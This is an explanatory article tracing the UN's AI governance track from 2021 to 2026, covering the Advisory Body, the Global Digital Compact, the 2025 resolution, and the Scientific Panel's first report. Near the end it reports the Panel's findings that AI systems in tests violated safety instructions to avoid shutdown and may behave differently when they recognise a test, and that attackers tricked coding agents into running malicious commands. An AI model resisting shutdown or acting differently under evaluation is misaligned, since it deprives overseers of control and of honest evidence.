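# The United Nations track on AI, 2021 to 2026: from "Our Common Agenda" to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

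## What the UN proposed on AI, 2021 to 2024

The United Nations track on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the proposals, negotiations and new bodies through which the UN has tried, since 2021, to give all 193 of its member states a part in governing AI. It began when the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a set of shared principles on digital technology in general, and a Summit of the Future where world leaders would agree on it. By 2026 the UN also had two bodies devoted to AI alone, neither of which can make rules for states or companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI. The Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of governments and others.

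### How the UN takes decisions

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly may discuss any matter within the scope of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, but its resolutions are recommendations. According to *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for organisers of student conferences, only the Security Council can pass resolutions that may bind states in law. The Assembly's binding decisions concern the running of the UN itself. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, in its entry *General Assembly*, lists the regular budget, elections to two UN councils, and the admission, suspension and expulsion of members. Resolutions on AI are not among these, so a state can vote for one and then ignore it without breaking the law.

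Because the Assembly cannot compel anyone, its members care about reaching agreement. Delegates negotiate a text word by word until no state insists on a vote, and the Assembly then adopts it "by consensus". Any one of the 193 member states can prevent this by requesting a vote. The United Nations estimates that about 80 per cent of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus.

Consensus is weaker than unanimity, because a state can let a text through and still object to parts of it. A secretariat note from UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on international trade law, gives an example from the 1970s. The commission reported that it had unanimously adopted a decision on arbitration. Its African members, who had voiced reservations about one paragraph, later told another UN body that there had been no consensus on that paragraph. Any representative may ask for a recorded vote, which leaves less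 room for such disputes because the minutes list how each state voted. In the Assembly's committees, a majority decides, and abstentions do not count.

The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff, the Secretariat. He can write reports, convene experts and press governments to take up an idea, but he cannot adopt anything on their behalf. His proposals and those of his advisers are therefore good evidence of what the UN leadership wanted and which options it considered, but they do not show that any government agreed or was willing to pay.

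The first Dialogue took place just under five years after the first proposal. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says that the resolution founding the Panel and the Dialogue dates from August 2025 and that the Panel's three-year term began on 12 February 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 September 2021 | Guterres presents "Our Common Agenda" to the General Assembly |
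| May 2023 | Guterres issues a policy brief on the Compact |
| 26 October 2023 | Guterres convenes the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence |
| 21 December 2023 | The Advisory Body publishes its interim report |
| 19 September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes its final report |
| 22 September 2024 | World leaders adopt the Compact at the Summit of the Future |
| 26 August 2025 | The Assembly sets up the Panel and the Dialogue (resolution 79/325) |
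| February 2026 | The Assembly votes to appoint the Panel's members |
| July 2026 | The Panel releases a preliminary report and the first Dialogue meets in Geneva |

### "Our Common Agenda" and its sentence on AI

In September 2020, on the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary, member states made 12 commitments, including one on digital cooperation, and asked the Secretary-General for recommendations on how to advance them. António Guterres presented his response, *Our Common Agenda* (United Nations, 2021), to the General Assembly a year later (IISD, 2021). The report, written during the pandemic, described a choice between "breakdown" and "breakthrough". Most of its proposals concerned vaccines, climate, poverty, peace and the interests of future generations.

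Under that commitment he proposed the Compact, in which the UN, governments, companies and civil society would together agree on principles for an "open, free and secure digital future for all". He suggested it might cover connecting people who had no Internet access, keeping the Internet from splitting into national networks, giving people choices about how others use their data, applying human rights online, and holding platforms accountable for discrimination and misleading content. Guterres put AI last, writing that the Compact "could also promote regulation of artificial intelligence" to ensure that it was "aligned with shared global values". He did not explain in that passage what the regulation would contain, who would write it or whose values would count as shared. In his plans for peace and security, he also called for internationally agreed limits on lethal autonomous weapons, which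 select and attack targets without a human decision.

The Summit of the Future was meant to address subjects on which international arrangements were new or out of date. Guterres listed seven possible tracks, including outer space, major risks and digital technology, and the Compact belonged to the digital technology track. He wanted the Summit to coincide with the Assembly's high-level week in September 2023, but it took place a year later. By then AI had become a much larger political subject.

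### AI moves to the centre

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Government initiatives on AI multiplied from 2023 on, and Guterres's plans changed with them. His policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (United Nations, 2023), dated 25 April 2023 and published in May, listed AI as one of three areas where cooperation was urgent, along with closing the digital divide and making the online space safe.

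Guterres argued that companies were racing to sell AI systems before anyone could explain their outputs, rely on them or assess their consequences. He complained that it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than an AI chatbot. Various groups had already written more than 100 sets of ethical principles for AI, with much in common, but he considered industry self-regulation insufficient.

He also had specific suggestions, some of them more demanding than anything in the 2021 report:

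- Governments and industry should urgently start a joint research effort to make AI systems safe, interpretable and aligned with human values.
- Governments should consider requiring that a minimum share of investment in AI go to governance and alignment, and should consider a fund for research on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival.
- They should consider prohibiting uses of technology that they could not justify under human rights law.
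- They should set up a high-level advisory body on AI, which would meet regularly, compare national and industry rules and suggest how to align them.

Guterres wanted a yearly Digital Cooperation Forum where governments, companies and civil society would review progress on the Compact as a whole but not negotiate outcomes.

Guterres first suggested an advisory body on AI in 2020, in a road map on digital cooperation. On 26 October 2023 he convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) himself, for one year, rather than wait for governments to create it. Donors paid for it outside the UN's regular budget, so he needed no Assembly vote on its funding.

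The Secretary-General chose the members from nominations by governments and a public call for candidates. The terms of reference required a balance of gender, age, region and expertise. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. The advisory body's slides, *Governing AI for Humanity*, gave an earlier count of more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI until the end of 2023, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Other members included the AI critic Abeba Birhane, the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI. All members served in a personal capacity, so their signatures did not commit their governments or employers.

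### The interim report and the participation gap

The Advisory Body published its interim report two months after it first met. The report set out five principles, among them that AI governance should include everyone and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. It also listed seven functions that an international institution could carry out, according to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023). The softest were watching for emerging risks and building scientific consensus. Next came making national rules compatible and pooling data, computing power and talent, and the hardest were peer review and enforcing norms. The members left open which institution would carry out these functions.

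The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI then held 18 expert sessions with more than 500 participants, received over 250 written submissions and surveyed around 350 experts on risk. It published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

Its best-known finding is a count of countries. The Advisory Body took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN that brought together governments from more than one region, and checked which states had joined each. The seven were:

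- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the Group of 20 large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by ministers of the Group of Seven, or G7 (2023)
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024)

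Seven countries had joined all seven initiatives and 118 had joined none. The 118 were 48 of Africa's 54 states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. None were in the group of Western European and similar states.

The sample affected both the highest and the lowest counts. Only G7 members could have joined all seven initiatives, because one was a G7 statement, and all seven members did. The Advisory Body left out regional agreements and did not count a country as taking part merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. It also left out UN texts. Had it included the General Assembly's resolution of March 2024 on safe and trustworthy AI, which passed unanimously, every country would have been counted in at least one initiative. The figure of 118 therefore describes only the groups and summits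 in which a minority of states had been working out AI policy, where participation clearly differed by region. It does not show which countries had AI laws of their own, or whether joining an initiative gave a country any influence over it.

### The seven recommendations

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed seven new bodies or mechanisms:

1. An international scientific panel on AI. Independent experts would publish a yearly report on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and special reports when new risks emerged.
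2. A policy dialogue on AI governance. Governments and others would meet twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings, to compare rules, discuss the panel's reports and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents.
3. An AI standards exchange. Standards organisations, companies and civil society would keep a register of definitions and technical standards and look for gaps. Words such as "fairness" and "safety" had no agreed meaning among the bodies that write standards.
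4. A capacity development network. Training centres affiliated with the UN would teach public officials and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to trainers, data and computing power.
5. A global fund for AI. It would collect money and contributions in kind, from public and private sources, and spend them on shared computing, data sets, models and testing tools for countries that could not obtain these otherwise.
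6. A global AI data framework. A UN body such as the trade law commission would start work on common principles for the data that developers use to train AI, including where the data come from, and on model contracts for sharing them.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat. A small staff reporting to the Secretary-General would support the other six and coordinate the UN's many agencies.

The first two proposals, the panel and the dialogue, belonged together. The Advisory Body compared them to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science, and the UN climate conferences, where governments negotiate using its findings. The comparison somewhat overstates the dialogue's role, since climate conferences can negotiate commitments and the dialogue was only for exchanging views. The fourth and fifth proposals responded to a shortage of computing power in developing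 countries. None of the world's 100 largest high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country, although the Advisory Body cautioned that this was a proxy, because most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs. The Advisory Body set a limited goal for the fund, to "put a floor under the AI divide", and did not promise access to the most advanced computing. Of the seven proposals, only the panel and the dialogue became new UN bodies on AI.

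### Why there was no AI agency

The terms of reference had invited the Advisory Body to recommend the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency for AI. Some of the organisations it consulted asked for an entity with "muscle and teeth". The members declined to recommend one for the time being, concluding that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Their consultations also suggested that states would first need treaty obligations for such an agency to enforce. They preferred to propose what the UN could achieve within a year.

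The Advisory Body also considered existing international agencies as models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps states with peaceful nuclear technology, and in return they accept safeguards against weapons. But nuclear technology depends on specific materials, many of them under state control, and nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to hide. The Advisory Body expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide, and the most powerful AI capabilities were spread across companies as well as states. The UN's civil aviation agency was also an imperfect match, because it is far easier to tell civilian aircraft from military ones than to separate civilian from military uses of a general-purpose AI model.

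The members based these judgements more on politics and institutional fit than on the size of the danger. They said they might reconsider if they saw the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the systems of 2024. An agency might then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses.

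The members acknowledged that AI moves fast and that a plan that waits for a threat to appear may respond too late. They proposed continuous scientific assessment and regular dialogue so that the world would not be taken by surprise. These measures help only if governments act on a warning, and governments would still have to decide whether to start negotiations on an agency.

### Objections to the Advisory Body's work

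Critics of the interim report asked what role the UN intended to play. Tech Policy Press, in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, asked whether it should build institutions, rely on existing ones, offer models for states to copy or merely act as "a kind of global scold". The final report was more definite, proposing that the UN connect and support the efforts of others through a small office. Global Partners Digital, a civil-society group, welcomed the exercise in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) as a possible opening for the UN to lead coordination in a fragmented field. The group was not a detached judge, however, as it had worked closely with the advisory body's members throughout.

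Respondents to the consultations raised narrower complaints. Many asked for detailed action plans, and the members added a list of first-year tasks for the proposed office, such as starting the fund's first projects within six months of its establishment. Others objected that the interim report contained too little about how companies obtain training data and keep their sources secret. The data framework was meant to address this. Respondents also demanded accountability and remedies when AI does harm. The final report affirmed both as principles, but none of the seven bodies would have had the power to order a company to do anything.

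*UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that UN documents since 2019 have warned about the power of a few technology firms while promoting a spread of AI that depends on those firms. A country can build its own data centre and still rely on foreign chips, cloud services and models. McNeil was criticising the UN's plans as of July 2026, including a global AI fund that might accept in-kind contributions from dominant firms. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had designed its fund the same way two years earlier, with companies donating computing time and models. It foresaw part of the problem and wanted an independent board with members from governments, business, philanthropy, civil society and the UN. Such a board could stop donors from steering the money, but the countries receiving help would still depend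 on the donors' technology.

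## What governments agreed: the Compact, the 2025 resolution and the votes

Governments first responded jointly to these ideas at the Summit of the Future in New York on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report. World leaders considered the Pact for the Future, a non-binding list of 56 actions on subjects from poverty to nuclear disarmament, with the Compact as an annex. The outcome was so uncertain that Guterres brought three speeches, one for approval, one for rejection and one for an unclear result, according to ABC News' *UN nations endorse a 'Pact of the Future'*.

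### Russia's late amendment

Under a silence procedure, the diplomats leading a negotiation circulate a text and treat it as agreed unless a delegation objects before a deadline. Delegations had repeatedly "broken silence" by objecting to earlier drafts, according to IISD's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024).

When the Summit opened, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, proposed an amendment backed by Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela. It would have added language against intervening in matters of national sovereignty and given priority to decisions between governments. UN (2024) described the effect as downplaying the role of civil society and business. The Republic of Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions.

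Some news reports misdescribed this vote. The Armenian broadcaster 1lurer (2024) reported that seven countries had voted against the Pact, when they had voted against setting the amendment aside. It listed China, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia among the abstainers. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact by consensus, and Russia distanced itself from the consensus on both, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. The 143 votes show how many states wanted to close the negotiation. The Assembly never voted separately on what the Compact says about AI, so the votes don't measure support for it.

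### What the Compact says about AI

International governance of AI is the last of the Compact's five objectives. Guterres called the Compact the first truly universal agreement on the subject. Its two firm decisions on AI were to establish the Panel and start the Dialogue. Governments left the size, membership and results of both to later negotiations. In most of the other clauses on AI, they encourage or request action. The table compares them with the Advisory Body's seven recommendations.

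| Recommendation | In the Compact | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Adopted | 40 members in office since February 2026 |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | Adopted, with no fixed frequency | Meets once a year, first in July 2026 |
| AI standards exchange | Weakened to an appeal for standards bodies to cooperate | The 2025 resolution creates no exchange |
| Capacity development network | Weakened to general support for training and partnerships | In July 2025 Guterres invited states to offer centres for a network |
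| Global fund for AI | Weakened to a request for financing options | Guterres reported in July 2025; still a plan in July 2026 |
| Global AI data framework | Left out, in favour of a working group on data governance in general | The 2025 resolution makes open data a subject for the Dialogue |
| AI office in the Secretariat | Weakened to plans for an office on digital technology in general | The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies handles AI among other subjects |

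The final report came too late to shape most of the Compact, though diplomats had the interim report from December 2023. A match between a recommendation and a clause therefore does not prove that the Advisory Body influenced the clause. The clause on the fund is an exception because it cites the Advisory Body by name.

### The proposed AI fund

The Compact asks the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options", taking the Advisory Body's proposal into account, and to submit them to the Assembly. This is weaker than what Euronews (2024) reported, which was that the Compact called on governments and companies to contribute to a global AI fund.

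Guterres's report, UN (2025), sorts countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0 mostly lack an AI strategy, stable electricity and usable data, while those in tier 4 train their own large models. Private investors rarely invest in the two lowest tiers because the returns are too low for the risk. Guterres therefore suggested a fund, financed mainly by governments and philanthropies, that would bring tier 0 countries up to a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models. He estimated that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries up one tier within two to four years.

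The main argument for a worldwide fund was that existing pledges were patchy. A summit on AI in Africa had resolved to create a $60 billion fund. Even if that fund reached all 54 African states, recent announcements might still leave out 48 vulnerable states elsewhere. Several announcements also came without an identified source of money.

The report is less convincing on how to raise the money. One option is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. At those rates, raising $1 billion would require between $2 trillion and $10 trillion in transactions. Guterres cited Unitaid, a global health agency that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. Passengers have to pay that charge, whereas platforms could stop donating at any time. He also suggested bonds that donors would repay over many years, and cancelling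 countries' debts if they spent the money on AI capacity instead, but these too depend on donors and creditors volunteering.

The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, lists only one milestone for this commitment, the submission of the report, and marks it as completed. By that measure, governments have met the commitment whether or not a fund opens.

### How observers judged the Compact

Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*, collected the views of seven people from research, advocacy, investment and politics about two weeks after the Summit. Several were relieved that there was any text. Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa thought agreement was perhaps "a triumph" amid such geopolitical tension, although negotiators had weakened the principles of equity and redress and the commitments to fund anything beyond AI. Rebecca MacKinnon of the Wikimedia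 Foundation thought unanimous adoption had required broad wording. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, noted that the text became vaguer with each revision as diplomats sought consensus.

Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council was harsher. He found the Compact weak on human rights, Internet governance and connectivity, and expected the new bodies to draw digital policy further into the UN, where governments dominate. Barbora Bukovská of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 pointed out that neither states nor companies had to comply with the Compact.

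The campaigner Jan Rydzak and the investor Lauren Compere were more hopeful, because both already press companies to change and could now cite a UN text. Rydzak counted ten requests to technology companies, including requests to respect human rights and give researchers data. Both disliked the request inviting companies to help design the frameworks for their own accountability.

These early opinions were about a text and are weak evidence of its effects. But Komaitis was right that nobody yet knew what the new bodies would do, because governments still had to negotiate that.

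### Negotiating the 2025 resolution

In November 2024 the president of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead the negotiations, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* dates their first draft, the "zero draft", to March 2025. Four revisions followed, known as rev1 to rev4.

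| Text (2025) | Who would choose the experts | Political outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 lead experts; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | A summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs |
| Rev1, 15 May | A 20-member appointment committee | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Rev2, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes a closed list of 40; the Assembly appoints them | A chapter on AI in the high-level review of the Compact |
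| Rev3, 24 June | As in rev2, but the list is no longer "closed" | An Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Rev4, 17 July | As in rev3 | A declaration negotiated by governments |
| Final text, 26 August | As in rev3 | Consultations on "common understandings" |

The drafts show what changed and when, but seldom who asked for each change. In their letter accompanying rev2 (UN, 2025), the ambassadors said they had combined member states' edits with their own compromise proposals.

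### Who picks the experts

The International Chamber of Commerce's response, ICC (2025), reproduces the zero draft clause by clause. Under that draft, 20 lead experts would have set the research priorities, appointed the heads of working groups and overseen every publication. The Assembly would have divided the seats of 40 advisers equally among the regional groups, but the advisers would only have contributed. Governments would therefore have had a large elected body with little authority. The Chamber liked the smaller committee because it could work quickly, and wanted it to include scientists from companies. An Oxford analysis, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, kept two separate bodies but suggested a council of 40 member states alongside 15 to 20 technical experts.

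Rev1 merged the two groups into one panel of 40 and had an independent committee choose its members. The Secretary-General would have appointed half of that committee. A new Assembly body, the Plenary on AI, would have elected the other half from governments' nominees, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil-society project that followed the talks. Rev2 removed both the committee and the Plenary. From then on, the Secretary-General was to hold an open call for candidates and recommend 40 of them to the Assembly.

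The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits whom the Secretary-General may recommend for the panel. He may recommend no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees, and he must give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. Rev2, an earlier draft, also required this for "other nominations", but the final text does not. The Secretary-General still has the stronger position, because the Assembly can appoint only people he has recommended.

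### Conflicts of interest, narrower tasks and the military limit

The zero draft obliged candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality. Rev2 only "encourages" disclosure, but includes a duty for those appointed to keep their disclosures up to date throughout their term. Rev3 changed "encourages" to "requires", and the final text keeps the requirement and the continuing duty. The resolution does not specify who examines the declarations, whether the public may see them or what happens if a member has a conflict, but it does require donations to the Panel and the Dialogue to be public.

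Negotiators also narrowed the Panel's task. The ambassadors' first outline, the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), tasked the Panel with scanning for future developments and issuing early warnings. Under the final text, the Panel synthesises and analyses existing research in one annual summary report, which must not prescribe policy, and may also produce thematic briefs. The International Chamber of Commerce had asked for a clear statement that the Panel would not do new research.

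The exclusion of military AI became firmer with each revision. The operative clauses of the zero draft did not mention it. In rev2, the preamble described the Compact's commitments as belonging to the "non-military domain". Rev3 applied the limit to the resolution itself. Rev4, in the version published by the UN, extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the final text keeps that wording. The civil-society group Global Partners Digital (GPD) warned in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the limit could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses. A hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose model, and the resolution does not explain how the Panel should separate civilian from military uses.

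### From a declaration to "common understandings"

The hardest question was whether the Dialogue should lead to a text in which governments make commitments. Rev3's plan for an Assembly resolution on AI governance proved contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Rev4 replaced the resolution with a declaration that governments would negotiate and that companies and civil society could also endorse.

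Ambassadors Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put rev4 under a silence procedure on 17 July, with a deadline of 1 p.m. the next day. The Assembly adopted a different text five weeks later, so at least one delegation probably objected.

In the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, will hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The result will feed into the high-level review of the Compact. The final version no longer mentions a declaration or negotiations, though governments could still write down what they agree. The zero draft provided for a review of the Panel and the Dialogue, while the final text lets the Assembly decide during the high-level review whether their terms of reference should continue.

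### Who gave way

GPD reported that in June 2025 the Group of 77 and China, the bloc in which developing countries negotiate together, refused to support the draft then under negotiation. The bloc wanted governments to have the leading role and the new bodies to help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws. Rev3, published a week later, met part of this demand. The words "capacity gaps" in rev2 became a full clause on access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills, and a new paragraph covered training by UN agencies. The timing suggests that the bloc's refusal helped, although the drafts cannot prove it. The bloc won no money, since the Secretariat must support both bodies "within existing resources" and any other funding depends on donations. According to the UN's summary of the adoption meeting, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the bloc, insisted that its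 "considerable flexibility" did not mean it had given up its core priorities.

The European Union's priorities were a scientifically independent Panel and a Dialogue open to civil society and business as well as governments, and the agreed text included both. EU members also accepted a good deal of language on capacity-building, which Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, presented as a benefit of the two bodies.

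Civil-society groups, which unlike governments could not block consensus, fared worse. GPD called rev2 a "clear regression" because it dropped the appointment committee and reduced the role of non-governmental groups in the Dialogue. GPD also wanted formal links to the UN's human rights office and to the reviews in which states examine one another's human rights records. The final text makes human rights a subject for discussion but creates no such links.

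### From consensus to a recorded vote

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's catalogue lists the Assembly's president as having submitted the draft. The United States had sponsored an earlier resolution, 78/265, in March 2024, when Joe Biden was US president. South Centre's *Global Digital Compact Charting a New Era in Digital Governance* (2025) counts that resolution among the UN's first truly global efforts towards regulating AI. Donald Trump had succeeded Biden by August 2025.

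At the August meeting the United States requested a recorded vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. It could have done the same to the AI resolution but let it pass, which does not mean that it approved. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

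The disagreement came to a vote in February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the 40 people Guterres had recommended for the Panel. The United States requested a recorded vote. It objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account. Its delegate wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

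The resolution gives the Panel no power to regulate and forbids it to prescribe policy, so this complaint seems to misdescribe the Panel. It applies better to the planned consultations on common understandings, because governments might later cite the non-binding result as a standard.

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, replied that developing countries had consistently called for a fair part in shaping AI governance, and regretted the request for a vote on such an important matter. The Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and 2 abstentions. Close American allies, including the EU's members, Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, joined a statement welcoming the Panel.

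Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. It said the candidate's links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank, could be a conflict of interest. Since the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine could not oppose one candidate without withholding support from the other 39.

The Assembly settled the Panel's terms by consensus in August 2025 and voted on its members in February 2026, so comparing the two decisions does not show whether support for the Panel changed. The February vote put on record an American objection that the earlier consensus had not. Few governments shared that objection strongly enough to vote with Washington, although 72 of the 193 member states neither voted nor abstained. The 117 governments that voted in favour did not commit themselves to funding the Panel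 or using its findings. The United Kingdom told the meeting that the Panel's legitimacy would depend on trust, and urged the new members to agree and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

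## The Panel's first report and the dispute over its independence

In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates. Guterres said in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which works on technical standards; UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency; and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which is part of his own Secretariat.

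The members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, the most that the 2025 resolution allows. Eight members are from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. The Panel's *Panel Members* page lists backgrounds in universities, companies, civil society and government.

The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, founded the research institute Mila and received the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Ressa, a Philippine journalist, co-founded the news site Rappler and received the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

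### Four months to a first report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). In mid-April its members were still preparing to meet in person for the first time, as Global Issues' *Putting humans at the centre* (2026) reported. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online before releasing their preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. Guterres said they had delivered "in record time", according to Common Dreams.

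The report is good evidence that experts from rival countries can agree on a text by a deadline, but it shows little about how independent they will be. Their independence becomes clear only when a powerful government, company or donor dislikes a finding, and the Panel has published no record of what members disputed or cut.

### What the members found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) organised its findings into seven domains. The table gives one example from each.

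| Domain | Example |
|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | In one study, the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | School students in Türkiye did 48 per cent better in maths practice with an ordinary chatbot, but worse in a later assessment |
| The economy | Employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 15 per cent, in relative terms, in occupations exposed to AI; Danish data showed almost no effect |
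| Security, systems and the environment | Attackers tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims from models tuned for persuasion convinced people as well as true ones did |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Machine translation from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" |
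| Management and governance | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, with little measurement of whether they work |

The Panel's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Its members described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they regulate but may have missed the chance to act by the time it exists. They gave several reasons why evidence arrives late. Models can memorise the answers to published tests, and may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Companies design most safety evaluations of their own products, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The members thought harder tests, monitoring after release and incident reports could reduce the problem.

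They also documented how few countries and companies build advanced AI. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent, and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. Private firms produced 91 per cent of notable models that year. The computing shares are estimates that exclude any clusters their owners kept secret.

The Panel's figure of 118 countries that take no part in major discussions of AI governance needs more caution. The Panel credited it to the UN's trade and development body. The figure matches the Advisory Body's 2024 count across seven initiatives, but the Panel did not mention that count's limits.

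### Losing control of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can plan and act towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, often with little human supervision. The Panel judged that the risk of losing control of agents grows as people give them more freedom, and that current oversight cannot manage this risk adequately. In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. AI developers reportedly used AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would leave less time to learn how to control the resulting systems.

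The members also did not think that adding a human reviewer would solve the problem. They wanted people to focus on tasks with great uncertainty, local context or ethical judgement, and on work that no automatic check can verify.

Bengio put the warning more starkly at the launch, saying in the UN's press release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is a weaker claim than a prediction of catastrophe, and the report gives no probability of one.

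### What the report leaves out

The Panel listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains in single tasks will add up across an economy
- how AI will change the labour market
- how far AI helps non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons
- AI's full environmental cost
- the effects of its supply chain, from mines to discarded hardware
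- whether governance instruments work
- how AI's effects on individuals add up to effects on society

The report does not cover military AI because the 2025 resolution confines the Panel to the non-military domain. The members also treated chemical and biological misuse as outside their mandate where it concerns the military.

The resolution also forbids policy prescriptions, a rule the members followed less strictly. They wrote that action is needed on AI agents and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. They called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for dialogue between governments, scientists and developers. They also started from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale, a political judgement that favours the organisation that houses the Panel.

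They also wrote that Guterres's proposed AI fund "may help" countries that cannot afford to develop AI alone. McNeil agreed with the Panel about dependence on foreign technology but thought the fund was an inadequate response. But the Panel could hardly have proposed breaking up the dominant firms without exceeding its mandate.

### How it differs from the climate panel

The Advisory Body had offered the IPCC as a model, but governments built something quite different.

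| | Climate panel (IPCC) | AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments agree the outline of each report | Members choose the topics of thematic briefs and may accept tasks from governments |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line | The members themselves |
| Length of a cycle | Roughly five to seven years | One year, with briefs in between |
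| Who decides the procedures | A plenary of member states | The 2025 resolution did not settle this |

Governments approve the climate panel's summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown it later but also lets them soften it. The AI Panel avoids that pressure and can publish much faster. But no government has accepted its findings, and any government can ignore a report it had no part in approving.

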